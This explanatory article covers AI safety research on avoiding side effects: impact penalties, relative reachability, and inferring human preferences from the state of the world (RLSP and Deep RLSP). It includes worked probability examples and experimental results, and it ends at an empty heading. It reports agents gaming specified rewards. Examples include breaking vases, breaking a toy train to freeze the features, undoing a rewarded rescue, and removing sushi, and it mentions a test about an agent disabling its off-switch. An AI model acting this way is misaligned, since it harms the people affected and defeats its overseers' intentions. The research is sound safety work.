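# Inferring harm from the state of the world, human norms or language model judgment

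## Why learn what not to disturb instead of writing it down?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number. An agent (the robot or program that acts) learns to maximize the sum of those numbers over time. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. Some side effects are harmful, some make no difference and a few are welcome. The side-effect problem is how to get an agent to avoid the harmful ones when nobody has listed them. One answer is to have the agent learn what to leave alone. It could learn this from the state people have left the world in, from how people behave, or from a language model's judgment of whether an action does harm.

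*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a household robot. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the way. The specified reward, meaning the reward somebody wrote down, depends only on the door. The robot walks through the vase without any malfunction, because that is the shortest route and the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

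A very small gain in reward can lead an agent to cause a harmful side effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments, laid out like chessboards, in which an agent typically gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. In one of them, a box blocks the way. The shorter path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer path pushes it aside so that the agent can still move it back. A hidden score, which represents what the designer really wants, subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. The agent never sees that score, so it takes the shorter path to save a step or two. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in their environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores wherever the two differed. The researchers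 had expected this because neither algorithm has any way to deal with the difference.

### The length of the list

Designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but it protects only vases. A robot that carries a box across a room can also scratch the furniture or bump into someone, and Leike and colleagues call writing down all such constraints labour-intensive and brittle. Designers usually patch the reward by hand each time they see the agent do something bad. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that this does nothing about effects that no one foresaw or observed. Shah and colleagues add that people forget to state these preferences because the world already satisfies them. Alice doesn't think to ask for a whole vase because the vase is already whole.

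AI researchers had met a similar asymmetry decades earlier, in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as the frame problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* explains with the example of painting an object and then moving it. One formula states that painting an object changes its colour, and another states that moving it changes its position. These two formulas don't imply that an object painted blue and then moved to the garden is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" for every such non-effect. M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, so a machine with 100 actions in a world of 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about properties that an action leaves unchanged.

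Logicians dealt with this problem by adopting a default, the "common sense law of inertia", which is the assumption that an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence to the contrary. Getting the default to work in formal logic was hard, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is now more or less solved. That solution doesn't address side effects, because inertia is a rule for predicting what will stay the same. Alice's robot may correctly predict that the vase will break and still have no reason to go round it. Shah and colleagues use the term "frame properties" for the unstated part of a task, the things that should stay as they are. A designer would have to write these down, or the agent would have to learn them.

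### Terms

A state describes the whole situation at one moment, such as "robot by the window, vase whole" in Alice's room. An action is something the agent can do next, such as stepping left. Many test environments also include a "no-op", the action of doing nothing. The dynamics are the rules by which actions and natural processes turn one state into the next. For example, if the robot steps onto the vase's square, the vase breaks and stays broken. A feature is a measured property of a state. In Shah and colleagues' version of the room, the features are the number of broken vases, whether the agent is standing on a carpet, and whether it is at one door or another.

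Reward is then a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

where each f is a feature of the state s and each θ is its weight. Suppose the specified reward has a weight of 10 on being at the purple door and 0 on everything else, while Alice's true reward also has a weight of −5 on each broken vase. The two agree on every state in which the vase is whole. Alice could watch the robot for weeks without noticing the mistake, until its shortest path happened to cross the vase.

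To learn weights from people, a machine needs a model of how people act that allows for mistakes. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it, so she favours better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. Suppose the extra steps needed to walk round a vase reduce Alice's reward by 1 unit. If she is indifferent to the vase, she takes the detour 27 per cent of the time. If breaking the vase would reduce her reward by 5 units, the detour is better by 4 units and she takes it 98 per cent of the time.

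Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this reasoning and infers reward from behaviour. In the example, Alice is about 3.7 times as likely to make a single detour if she cares about the vase as if she doesn't. Given more behaviour, an IRL algorithm searches for the weights that make all of it most probable.

### Impact penalties

There is a way to approach the problem that needs no inference about people at all. The designer keeps the task reward and subtracts a general charge for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write what the agent receives at each step as

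r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets how much the penalty counts. The number β is there to separate cases like these: an agent crossing a room should go round a vase, but an agent making an omelette should break the eggs. A large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, and a slightly quicker walk doesn't outweigh the penalty for the vase. A constraint, which is a limit the agent must respect however much reward breaking it would bring, has no such give. Under a constraint never to make the starting state unreachable, the omelette is impossible.

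The simplest way to measure deviation is by the distance between two lists of features, but the result depends on which features are listed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related point about inertia, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so flipping one switch changes an astronomical number of facts. Whether an action leaves "most things" alone depends on which properties one counts, and a penalty on changed features has the same weakness.

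Later measures count lost options instead. A crude version only checks how easily the agent can still get back to the baseline state, and it gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages over every possible state x how much harder x has become to reach:

d(s′; b) = average over x of max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

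Here R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never reach x from s. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking more vases makes more states unreachable.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes attainable utility preservation, which replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one. For each function, the agent compares the most reward it could still collect if it took action a now with the most it could collect if it did nothing now. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences. The future-task method of 2020 is similar to both attainable utility preservation and the reachability method. It gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to reach goals drawn at random from all possible states, because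 a broken vase matters if somebody may later want to put flowers in it.

These methods get a surprising amount right without any data about people. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to stop the agent from causing the side effect. Given a perfect model of its environment, their agent passed all five gridworld tests, which included not bumping into a pacing human and not disabling its own off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus in puzzles where the agent must collect coins and can reach them faster by shoving boxes into dead ends. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded for reversibility lost that reward whatever it did, and it caused 2 side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle, the same as an agent with no bonus. The exact future-task agent caused none. In the three-box puzzle, however, the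 exact method ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode. All of this evidence comes from very small worlds.

Choosing the baseline has proved harder than choosing the measure. If b is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people and processes from changing anything. In one of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and agents with a starting-state baseline and either of the two option-counting measures took the dish off the belt. Shah and colleagues saw a stranger case in which an agent was penalised for any departure from the initial features. It immediately broke a toy train that was running round a track, which kept the train's position from changing.

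If b is instead the state that would have come about had the agent never acted, the sushi is safe, but the agent can gain by undoing what it was rewarded for. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline world. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, removes this incentive. But in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued against the stepwise baseline with another example. An agent opens the door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

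The two vase examples are hard for any baseline to handle together. The agent at the belt and an agent that closes the door both restore what would have happened without them. The first is wrong to do so and the second is right because people want vases whole, and a penalty defined without reference to people doesn't include that fact.

The same gap explains why impact penalties also block changes that people want. Shah and colleagues tested this with a train that stops after ten time steps unless the robot fits a fresh battery from a limited supply. Both a penalty on changed features and relative reachability counted using a battery as a side effect. When the specified reward covered the running train, the agents fitted the battery only if the penalty weight β was small. When the reward covered only the door, they let the train stop. Tuning β can therefore separate wanted changes from damage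 only if the reward already includes the wanted changes, because any that the designer leaves out are penalized like damage.

Shah and colleagues also suggest that doing nothing seems a sensible baseline because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so action is more likely than inaction to spoil it. If that is right, impact penalties have always relied on human preferences without learning them. The 2018 paper on impact penalties also suggests using preferences directly, by weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them and learning those weights from human feedback.

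### Three sources of learned harm

The state of the world is the least obvious source. If Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still whole, she was probably taking care, because many careless routes would have broken it. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses this reasoning to infer weights on features. It requires the environment's dynamics to distinguish what people brought about from what would have been there anyway.

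Observing people's behavior provides more information than observing only its result, because it also shows their choices. Methods that learn constraints look for reward that people pass up. For example, if Alice takes the long way round, something may forbid the short way. This inference only works if the observer has a fair idea of her goal, because they can't recognize a detour without knowing the destination.

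A language model can judge harm without observing Alice. Somebody describes the planned action and asks whether it is harmful, and the model's answer draws on the writing and human ratings it was trained on. The judgment will not account for the vase if the description leaves it out.

| Source | Data | What has to hold | Evidence about the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The state when the agent is switched on, plus the dynamics and a set of features | People acted there long enough to leave traces, and acted roughly in line with what they want | It is still whole although Alice has been walking about |
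| Observed conduct | Records of people going about their tasks | The people observed know the rules and mostly keep them; their goals are known or can be inferred | Alice walks round it |
| Language model's judgment | A description of the action, and whatever the model absorbed in training | The description contains what matters, and the model's idea of harm fits the people affected | The model rates breaking it as harmful |

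Krakovna and colleagues thought it unclear how well an agent could learn to avoid side effects from human oversight, and judged a built-in penalty more robust. They had demonstrations and human feedback in mind, not language models. They expected success to depend on how varied the training settings were and how well the agent generalised from them, both of which are hard to measure. They also suggested combining the two approaches by starting with the penalty and correcting it with human data. One of Shah and colleagues' own tests supports this caution about learning. In that test, a vase stood far from any route Alice would plausibly have taken, and the robot knew where she had started. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero and the robot broke the vase, while the agents with impact penalties walked round it.

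## How can a single state of the world show what people care about?

Anyone who finds a house of cards on a table knows not to knock it over, even if nobody has told them not to. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) uses this example to explain the reasoning behind RLSP. Someone must have built the house of cards, and people don't go to that much trouble over something they don't care about.

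An intact vase can also be a sign of effort, in this case the effort of not breaking it. If Alice wanted the vase in her room broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't mind either way, she would probably have knocked it over by now. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account of their method, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) make the same argument about a clean floor. If the people in the house didn't care about dirt, somebody would have walked in with dirty shoes at some point.

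Many facts about a room don't show what people care about. Vases gather dust whatever Alice wants, so a dusty vase is no reason to think she likes dust. The carpets in Shah and colleagues' room look the same whether or not Alice has walked on them, so the robot can't tell from the final state if she avoids them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper that treats many kinds of human feedback as choices that reveal a reward, describes a carpet that does provide evidence, because walking on it would leave a mark. People can reach a goal by a paved path or across the carpet, and the carpet is pristine. They must have kept off it on purpose, so the robot should probably keep off it too.

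### The vase in numbers

A small calculation shows roughly how strong the evidence is. It simplifies RLSP by allowing only two hypotheses about Alice and one decision per trip. As before, the detour round the vase reduces Alice's reward by 1. A broken vase has weight 0 under the hypothesis "does not care" and −5 under "cares". The robot initially assigns the two hypotheses equal probability.

The Boltzmann-rational model then gives the same detour probabilities as before, here to three decimal places:

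P(detour | does not care) = 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.269

P(detour | cares) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982

The robot didn't see the trip, but it sees that the vase is whole, which means Alice took the detour. Bayes' rule then gives

P(cares | vase whole) = 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.269) = 0.785

If Alice took the detour on three separate trips, the probability of the detour under each hypothesis is cubed, and the belief that she cares rises to 0.980. The robot could also consider a third hypothesis, that Alice wants the vase broken, with a weight of +5 on a broken vase. She would then take the detour only 0.25 per cent of the time, so a single detour would almost rule out this hypothesis.

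The result is very different if the vase stands in a corner that would take Alice 5 extra units to reach. Even if she doesn't care about the vase, she leaves it alone on 99.3 per cent of her trips because she has no reason to go there.

| Situation | P(vase whole), does not care | P(vase whole), cares | Belief that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on her route, one trip | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.785 |
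| Vase on her route, three trips | 0.019 | 0.947 | 0.980 |
| Vase off her route, one trip | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.502 |

One trip Alice makes past the vase in her way provides as much evidence as about 194 trips past the vase in the corner. The more easily a careless person would have damaged an object, the more we learn from finding it intact.

### From one state to a reward function

Shah and Krasheninnikov first describe a method that would be far too slow to run. The robot simulates what Alice would have done under each possible reward function and keeps the functions that lead to the room it sees. The calculation above did this for two reward functions, but RLSP has to search over weights that can take any value, on several features at once, for a person who may have taken dozens of steps.

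Shah and colleagues built RLSP by adapting Maximum Causal Entropy IRL, a method Brian Ziebart introduced. That method usually takes a set of trajectories, which are complete records of the states someone passed through and the actions they took. RLSP gets only the last state of one trajectory, s₀, and has to infer the rest.

**Modelling Alice.** For any candidate weights θ, RLSP calculates how Alice would act. It starts at the last time step and works backwards, using three formulas:

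Q_t(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′), summed over next states s′

V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a)), summed over actions a

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Here θ·f(s) is the weighted sum of features, and the dynamics give P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The value of an action, Q, is the reward in the current state plus the value of wherever the action leads. The value of a state, V, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q values, a softened version of the maximum Q that a perfect planner would use. The policy π is the resulting probability of each action. In the vase example, an indifferent Alice values the straight route at 0 and the detour at −1. V is then ln(e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.313, and the probability of the detour is exp(−1 − 0.313) = 0.269, as before.

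Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain where this model comes from. The model describes a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in her choices. The bonus lets the algorithm treat bad choices as random mistakes. People often choose badly, and an algorithm that assumed perfect planning could find no sensible reward function that fits what they did. "Causal" means that the bonus covers only randomness in her choices, given what she knows when she makes them. If it also covered randomness in outcomes, the model would be biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

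**Summing over the past.** Let s₋T be the state T steps before the robot was switched on, and let τ be a possible trajectory from s₋T to s₀. The probability of that trajectory is

p(τ | θ) = p(s₋T) × Π π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where the product runs over the T steps. Each step contributes the probability that Alice chose the action and the probability that the action had the effect it did. The robot doesn't know which trajectory occurred, so RLSP adds up the probabilities of all those that end in the observed state:

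p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past τ that ends in s₀

This is the likelihood of the observed state. If the vase is whole in s₀, a past in which Alice broke it contributes nothing to the sum. Weights that make Alice likely to break the vase therefore give s₀ a low likelihood.

**Improving the weights.** RLSP starts with a guess at θ and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the logarithm of the likelihood fastest. That direction is the gradient:

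∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The last factor is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if somebody had recorded the trajectory τ. RLSP averages these gradients over all possible pasts, weighting each by the probability of that past given the observed state and the current guess.

When each action has only one possible outcome, RLSP computes the gradient for a single trajectory by counting the features along it and subtracting the features Alice would be expected to produce from the same starting point if the current guess of her reward were right. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which extends the method to larger simulated environments, describes this as moving towards "what the human must have done" and away from what she would do if she had the guessed reward.

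In the vase example, suppose the current guess is that broken vases have weight 0. Alice would then break the vase on 73.1 per cent of trips, but s₀ has no broken vases. The gradient is 0 − 0.731 = −0.731, so the weight goes down. When the weight reaches −5, the expected number of broken vases is only 0.018, so the gradient is close to zero.

When outcomes are partly random, the gradient needs a correction, because Alice may have ended up in a state by luck and not because she wanted it. The usual form of Maximum Causal Entropy IRL omits this correction because good and bad luck average out over many recorded trajectories. RLSP has only one state to learn from, so Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient, including the correction.

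**Avoiding the full list of pasts.** With five possible actions and 20 time steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences of actions. RLSP avoids listing them by using dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. It moves forward from s₋T one step at a time and keeps two quantities for every state. One is p(s), the probability that Alice is in that state at that time. The other is G(s), which adds up the gradients of all the pasts that lead there, each multiplied by its probability. The updates are

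p(s′) = Σ p(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

G(s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [p(s) g(s, a) + G(s)]

where both sums run over the previous states s and actions a. The term g(s, a) measures how far an action changes the features Alice can expect to produce, compared with what she could expect before she chose it. At the end, the gradient is G(s₀) divided by p(s₀).

Two pasts that reach the same state at the same time can share all later calculations, so the work grows with the number of states and time steps rather than the number of pasts. RLSP still needs an entry for every state, which is practical in a gridworld but impossible in a real house.

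The likelihood alone doesn't always give a sensible answer. In the vase example, a more negative weight always makes the detour slightly more certain, so the best weight would be minus infinity. RLSP therefore adds a prior, which describes how likely different weights are before the robot sees the room. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, a bell curve that gives more probability to weights near its centre. With a centre of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best weight for a broken vase in the example is −0.60 after one trip and −1.29 after three.

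RLSP returns only the most probable set of weights. Shah and colleagues also tried an algorithm that draws many samples from the range of plausible weights, but it was slower and noisier in early experiments and they didn't test it further.

**Giving the robot a task.** The inferred reward can't direct the robot by itself. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards s₀, so the reward it infers will very likely rate s₀ as the best possible state. A robot that starts in s₀ and follows only this reward will usually do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore added the specified reward:

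θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

The number λ sets the weight of the specified reward, and the researchers tuned it for every method they tested. They also tried putting the specified reward into the prior by centring the bell curve on θ_spec. The two approaches performed about equally well, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust. Neither removes the conflict between an inferred reward for keeping things as they are and a specified reward for changing something.

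### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues built five small environments, one of which had an easy and a hard version. Each had a true reward and a specified reward that usually left out part of the true one. They measured how much true reward the robot collected, as a fraction of the maximum possible.

They compared RLSP with three baselines. The first agent follows only the specified reward. The second also receives a penalty whenever the features differ from those in s₀. The third uses a version of Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure that counts a state as lost only when the agent can no longer reach it. In this first round of tests, they gave RLSP Alice's exact starting state.

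| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, easy | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
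| Far-away vase | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the room with a vase in the way, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot went round the vase to reach the purple door. RLSP also mistakenly gave carpets a small positive weight, as if Alice might like them, because most of the routes she could have taken from her known starting point happened to cross a carpet. The error did no harm in this room.

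**Toy train.** The train breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP gave broken trains and broken vases negative weights, and the robot walked over a carpet but avoided both objects. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position. The position keeps changing, but the train moves by itself, so Alice's preferences wouldn't help explain where it is. The agent with a penalty on changed features couldn't make this distinction, so it broke the train to keep it still. Relative reachability passed because a broken train can't be mended.

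In the apple collection task, the specified reward was zero everywhere, so the robot had no instructions. The room has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP gave a positive weight to apples in the basket and a negative weight to apples on trees, and the robot went on picking apples. It also gave a small positive weight to carrying an apple, which was spurious but again harmless.

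None of the baselines could pass this test. An agent with a reward of zero has no reason to prefer one action to another, and a penalty can discourage changes but can't give the agent a reason to make one. The result shows that a state can hold evidence about goals as well as things to avoid. Shah and colleagues weren't sure this was desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it had inferred when Alice had asked for a different one.

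In the **batteries** environment, the train needs fresh batteries from a limited supply. There were two batteries when Alice started and one when the robot arrived, and the train was still running. The specified reward includes keeping the train running in the easy version but not in the hard one.

RLSP passed both. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and also that she disliked batteries. The second inference is probably wrong, but a dislike of batteries would have led to nearly the same state, because someone who wants to get rid of batteries will also put one in the train. The robot picked up the remaining battery, went to the purple door and left the door only to deliver the battery. This is RLSP's clearest advantage over impact penalties.

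RLSP failed only the far-away vase test. Alice could have broken the vase only by going far out of her way, so the intact vase was almost no evidence that she cared about it, as in the last row of the vase calculation.

This failure comes partly from the prior, as well as from the lack of evidence. In the vase calculation, the robot assumed that Alice either minds broken vases or is indifferent to them. Even with a belief of 0.50 that she minds, it would go round, because it would give a broken vase an average weight of −2.5 and a detour subtracts only 1. Under a prior centred at zero, Alice is equally likely to mind broken vases and to enjoy them, so the best guess stays near zero when the evidence is weak. A prior that favoured minding would have saved the vase, but a designer would have to know in advance which features should have such a prior.

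Returning a single set of weights makes this worse, because a weight of zero can mean either that Alice had many chances to protect the vase and took none, or that she never had a chance. The sampling algorithm could distinguish these cases, because the range of plausible weights would be much wider in the second. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could use this information to act cautiously, or to ask Alice about the features it is unsure of.

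The six results come from environments that the researchers designed to illustrate the method's strengths and limits, so counting passes and failures doesn't give a success rate. RLSP also had more information than the impact penalties, which didn't use where Alice had been.

### When the robot doesn't know where Alice started

A robot in a real house would rarely know the state of the room at an exact moment in the past. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a uniform prior over the starting state, s₋T, which treats every possible state as equally likely. RLSP then has to account for many more possible pasts.

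This repaired the failure with the far-away vase. Alice might now have started at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to the black door goes through the vase. In some possible pasts, she therefore had a real opportunity to break it, so the intact vase is evidence that she cares about it. In the simplified calculation, if there is one chance in five that the vase lay on Alice's route, a single trip raises the belief that she cares to 0.54. The change is small, but a robot whose starting weight is zero needs only a change large enough to make the detour worthwhile.

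Shah and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, since the robot did better when it knew less. They attribute it to overfitting, in which the algorithm relies too heavily on the few pasts consistent with a known start and finish. There is reason to be cautious about fixing this by telling the robot less, though. When Alice started in the far corner, the vase was never at risk, and the robot treats the intact vase as evidence of what she cares about only because it is mistaken about where she might have been. Its answer is right because Alice does care about vases, but the same reasoning would also protect an object she wouldn't have minded losing.

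In the other environments, the uniform prior mostly made the inferred weights smaller:

- The weight on broken vases became less negative, because many of the added pasts never brought Alice near a vase. The mistaken preference for carpets disappeared, since many of these pasts didn't cross one.
- The weight on broken trains became slightly more negative. Shah and colleagues suggest that some of the new starting points were closer to the train and gave Alice more chances to break it.
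- Apples in the basket got a smaller positive weight. The basket might have held one or two apples from the start, in which case Alice had picked fewer of them and was less interested. The robot still harvested apples.
- Batteries got a slightly smaller negative weight, because one might already have been missing. The robot still delivered the remaining battery in both versions.

### When the robot is wrong about how long she was there

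RLSP also needs a value for T, the number of steps Alice took before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when this value is wrong. They kept the uniform prior for these tests because, with a known starting state and the wrong T, often no sequence of T steps could have led to s₀.

If the assumed T is too short, the algorithm has too little behaviour to learn from. One or two actions could have served many goals, so it stays uncertain about all the weights. The robot then does about as well as it would with the specified reward alone, so it may still break the vase.

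Assuming too long a T has opposite effects on things to avoid and things to do. A vase that has survived 100 steps is stronger evidence of care than one that has survived 10, so the robot becomes more confident that it should leave the vase alone. In the vase calculation, a robot that mistook three trips for ten would have a belief of more than 0.99999 instead of 0.980. The extra confidence is unjustified, but it makes the robot more careful.

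With apples, the same error leads the robot to conclude that Alice didn't want them much, since she picked only two in 100 steps and had time to pick many more. In the battery environment, if Alice was there for 100 steps, s₀ is only possible if she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in the train. No reward function makes this very likely, and the robot's performance gets worse.

Shah and colleagues concluded that T needs to be set with some care, although errors did little damage in their tests. They warned that errors might do more damage outside gridworlds. People make plans that take months, and a robot that assumes too short a T may see only the middle of one. It could then infer a bad reward, which is worse than an uncertain one.

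### What the robot has to be told

The 2019 version of RLSP depends on two things that the researchers supplied by hand. One is the dynamics, a model of how the world changes. It has to include, for example, that trains move by themselves and that apples don't get into baskets by themselves. If it left out that dust settles, the robot could infer from a dusty vase that Alice had worked to make it dusty. The robot can't learn the dynamics from s₀, because one state doesn't show how anything changes.

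RLSP also depends on its list of features. It could give broken vases a negative weight because a researcher had already defined "number of broken vases" as a feature. The algorithm worked out whether Alice wanted more or less of each feature on a short list, and how strongly, but not which features belonged on the list. Without some restriction of this kind, a reward only for being in exactly the observed state would explain that state very well but give the robot no guidance about any other.

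Shah and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic and present the experiments as a demonstration of the idea. They expected later work to relax the assumptions. Two years later, Lindner and colleagues replaced the hand-made features with learned ones, but their algorithm still needed a simulator of the environment.

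## Does inference from the state work outside small gridworlds?

The 2019 version of RLSP keeps a table with an entry for every possible state, so it can't handle a robot whose joints move continuously. In 2021, some of the same researchers replaced the table with neural networks and tried to recover a simulated robot's skill from a snapshot of its body. Roboticists who work on household tidying have instead built systems that infer where people want things from how they have already filled their shelves and tables.

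### Simulating the past with neural networks

Lindner and colleagues tested their extended algorithm, Deep RLSP, in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers train jointed figures to run, hop or balance. The main figure was the half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged runner. A MuJoCo state lists joint positions and velocities, so a single state also contains information about how the figure is moving.

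In the gridworlds, a researcher defined each feature by hand. Deep RLSP learns its features with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that encodes each state as a list of numbers (30 in this case) and learns to reconstruct the state from that list. The autoencoder trains on recordings of the figure moving at random. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, because one state holds too little information to infer a reward that could take any form.

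**Running time backwards.** The original algorithm added up every past that could have led to the observed state s₀. Deep RLSP samples likely pasts using two more networks. The inverse policy takes a state and predicts which action Alice has just taken to reach it. The inverse dynamics model takes the state and that action and predicts the state she was in before. Alternating between them produces a past of any length:

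s₀ → a₋₁ → s₋₁ → a₋₂ → s₋₂ → …

The inverse dynamics model learns from 1,000 recordings of random movement. The inverse policy has to keep learning because Alice's likely past actions depend on the current guess about her reward.

**Running it forwards again.** Each backward run ends in a possible starting state, s₋T. From there, a simulator runs forwards with a policy trained to maximize the currently guessed reward. The gradient is the difference between the two:

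∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) ≈ average feature totals of the backward runs − average feature totals of the forward runs

The two can differ because only the backward runs have to include s₀. If the vase is whole in s₀, it is whole in every backward run, whatever the current guess about Alice's reward. This formula omits the 2019 gradient's correction for luck, which takes a lot of computation.

**Growing the horizon.** Small errors in the inverse models compound with each step into the past, so Deep RLSP starts with a horizon of T = 1 and lengthens it one step at a time, up to 10. Lindner and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 30 and got worse results. T no longer represents how long Alice was in the room, so a wrong value matters less than it did in the gridworlds. However, the inverse models no longer take into account where she started. For example, if Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport,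 her likely flight depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. Lindner and colleagues tried to account for this by giving more weight to backward runs that ended near a plausible starting state, but it made little difference in their tests.

### How well it recovered a skill

For each task, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. They used Deep RLSP to infer a reward from those states, trained a new policy on the inferred reward, and scored that policy with the true reward.

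One of the two main baselines for Deep RLSP was feature averaging, a much simpler method that ignores the past. It uses the features of the observed state, scaled to a standard length, as the reward weights, so it rewards the agent for reaching similar states. Given several observed states, it averages their features. The other was GAIL, a standard imitation method, which also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed.

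The scores below are for a single observed state (a single transition for GAIL). Each is the mean of three runs, with the standard error in brackets.

| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Feature averaging | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
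| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, a fall reduces the score | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |

On the forward-running task, Deep RLSP reached 35 per cent of the score of the policy trained on the true reward, and feature averaging reached 49 per cent. The standard errors are too large to rank the two methods, and with 10 observed states Deep RLSP was slightly ahead, at 6,917 to 6,245. The result was clearer for running backwards, where feature averaging reached 93 per cent from one state and stayed well ahead of Deep RLSP with 10 and 50.

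The hopper, a one-legged jumper, scored badly in the first version because it jumped but often fell, which ended the run. GAIL's hopper scored higher by standing still or falling slowly.

Feature averaging does well at running because the snapshot includes velocity. An agent that tries to resemble a cheetah in mid-stride will run, even if it doesn't model how the cheetah got there. On the pendulum, feature averaging scored only 6 out of 1,000. A likely reason is that its reward keeps rising as the features move further in the observed direction. That suits running, where faster is better, but a balanced pole has to stay near the middle of its range.

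Deep RLSP's pendulum score is weak evidence that simulating the past solves this problem. A mean of 303 with a standard error of 299 across three runs implies that one run scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. The training data also had to include recordings of an expert policy balancing the pole, because the pole fell so quickly under random movement.

The balancing cheetah is a better demonstration. A separate algorithm had discovered a skill in which the cheetah moves slowly forward on its front leg. No reward function defines this skill, so Lindner and colleagues judged the results by watching videos. Given one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on one leg and hop forward, although the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. Feature averaging produced nothing like the skill. GAIL's cheetah balanced on its front leg and head but barely moved.

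Deep RLSP needed more evidence to learn a second skill, taking big leaps. The cheetah hopped erratically when the algorithm was given one state, and matched the original behavior fairly closely when it was given 50. The researchers suggest that a cheetah caught in mid-air could be doing many things, whereas a balancing cheetah's low velocities rule out most other explanations, such as a flip.

### When the past matters for side effects

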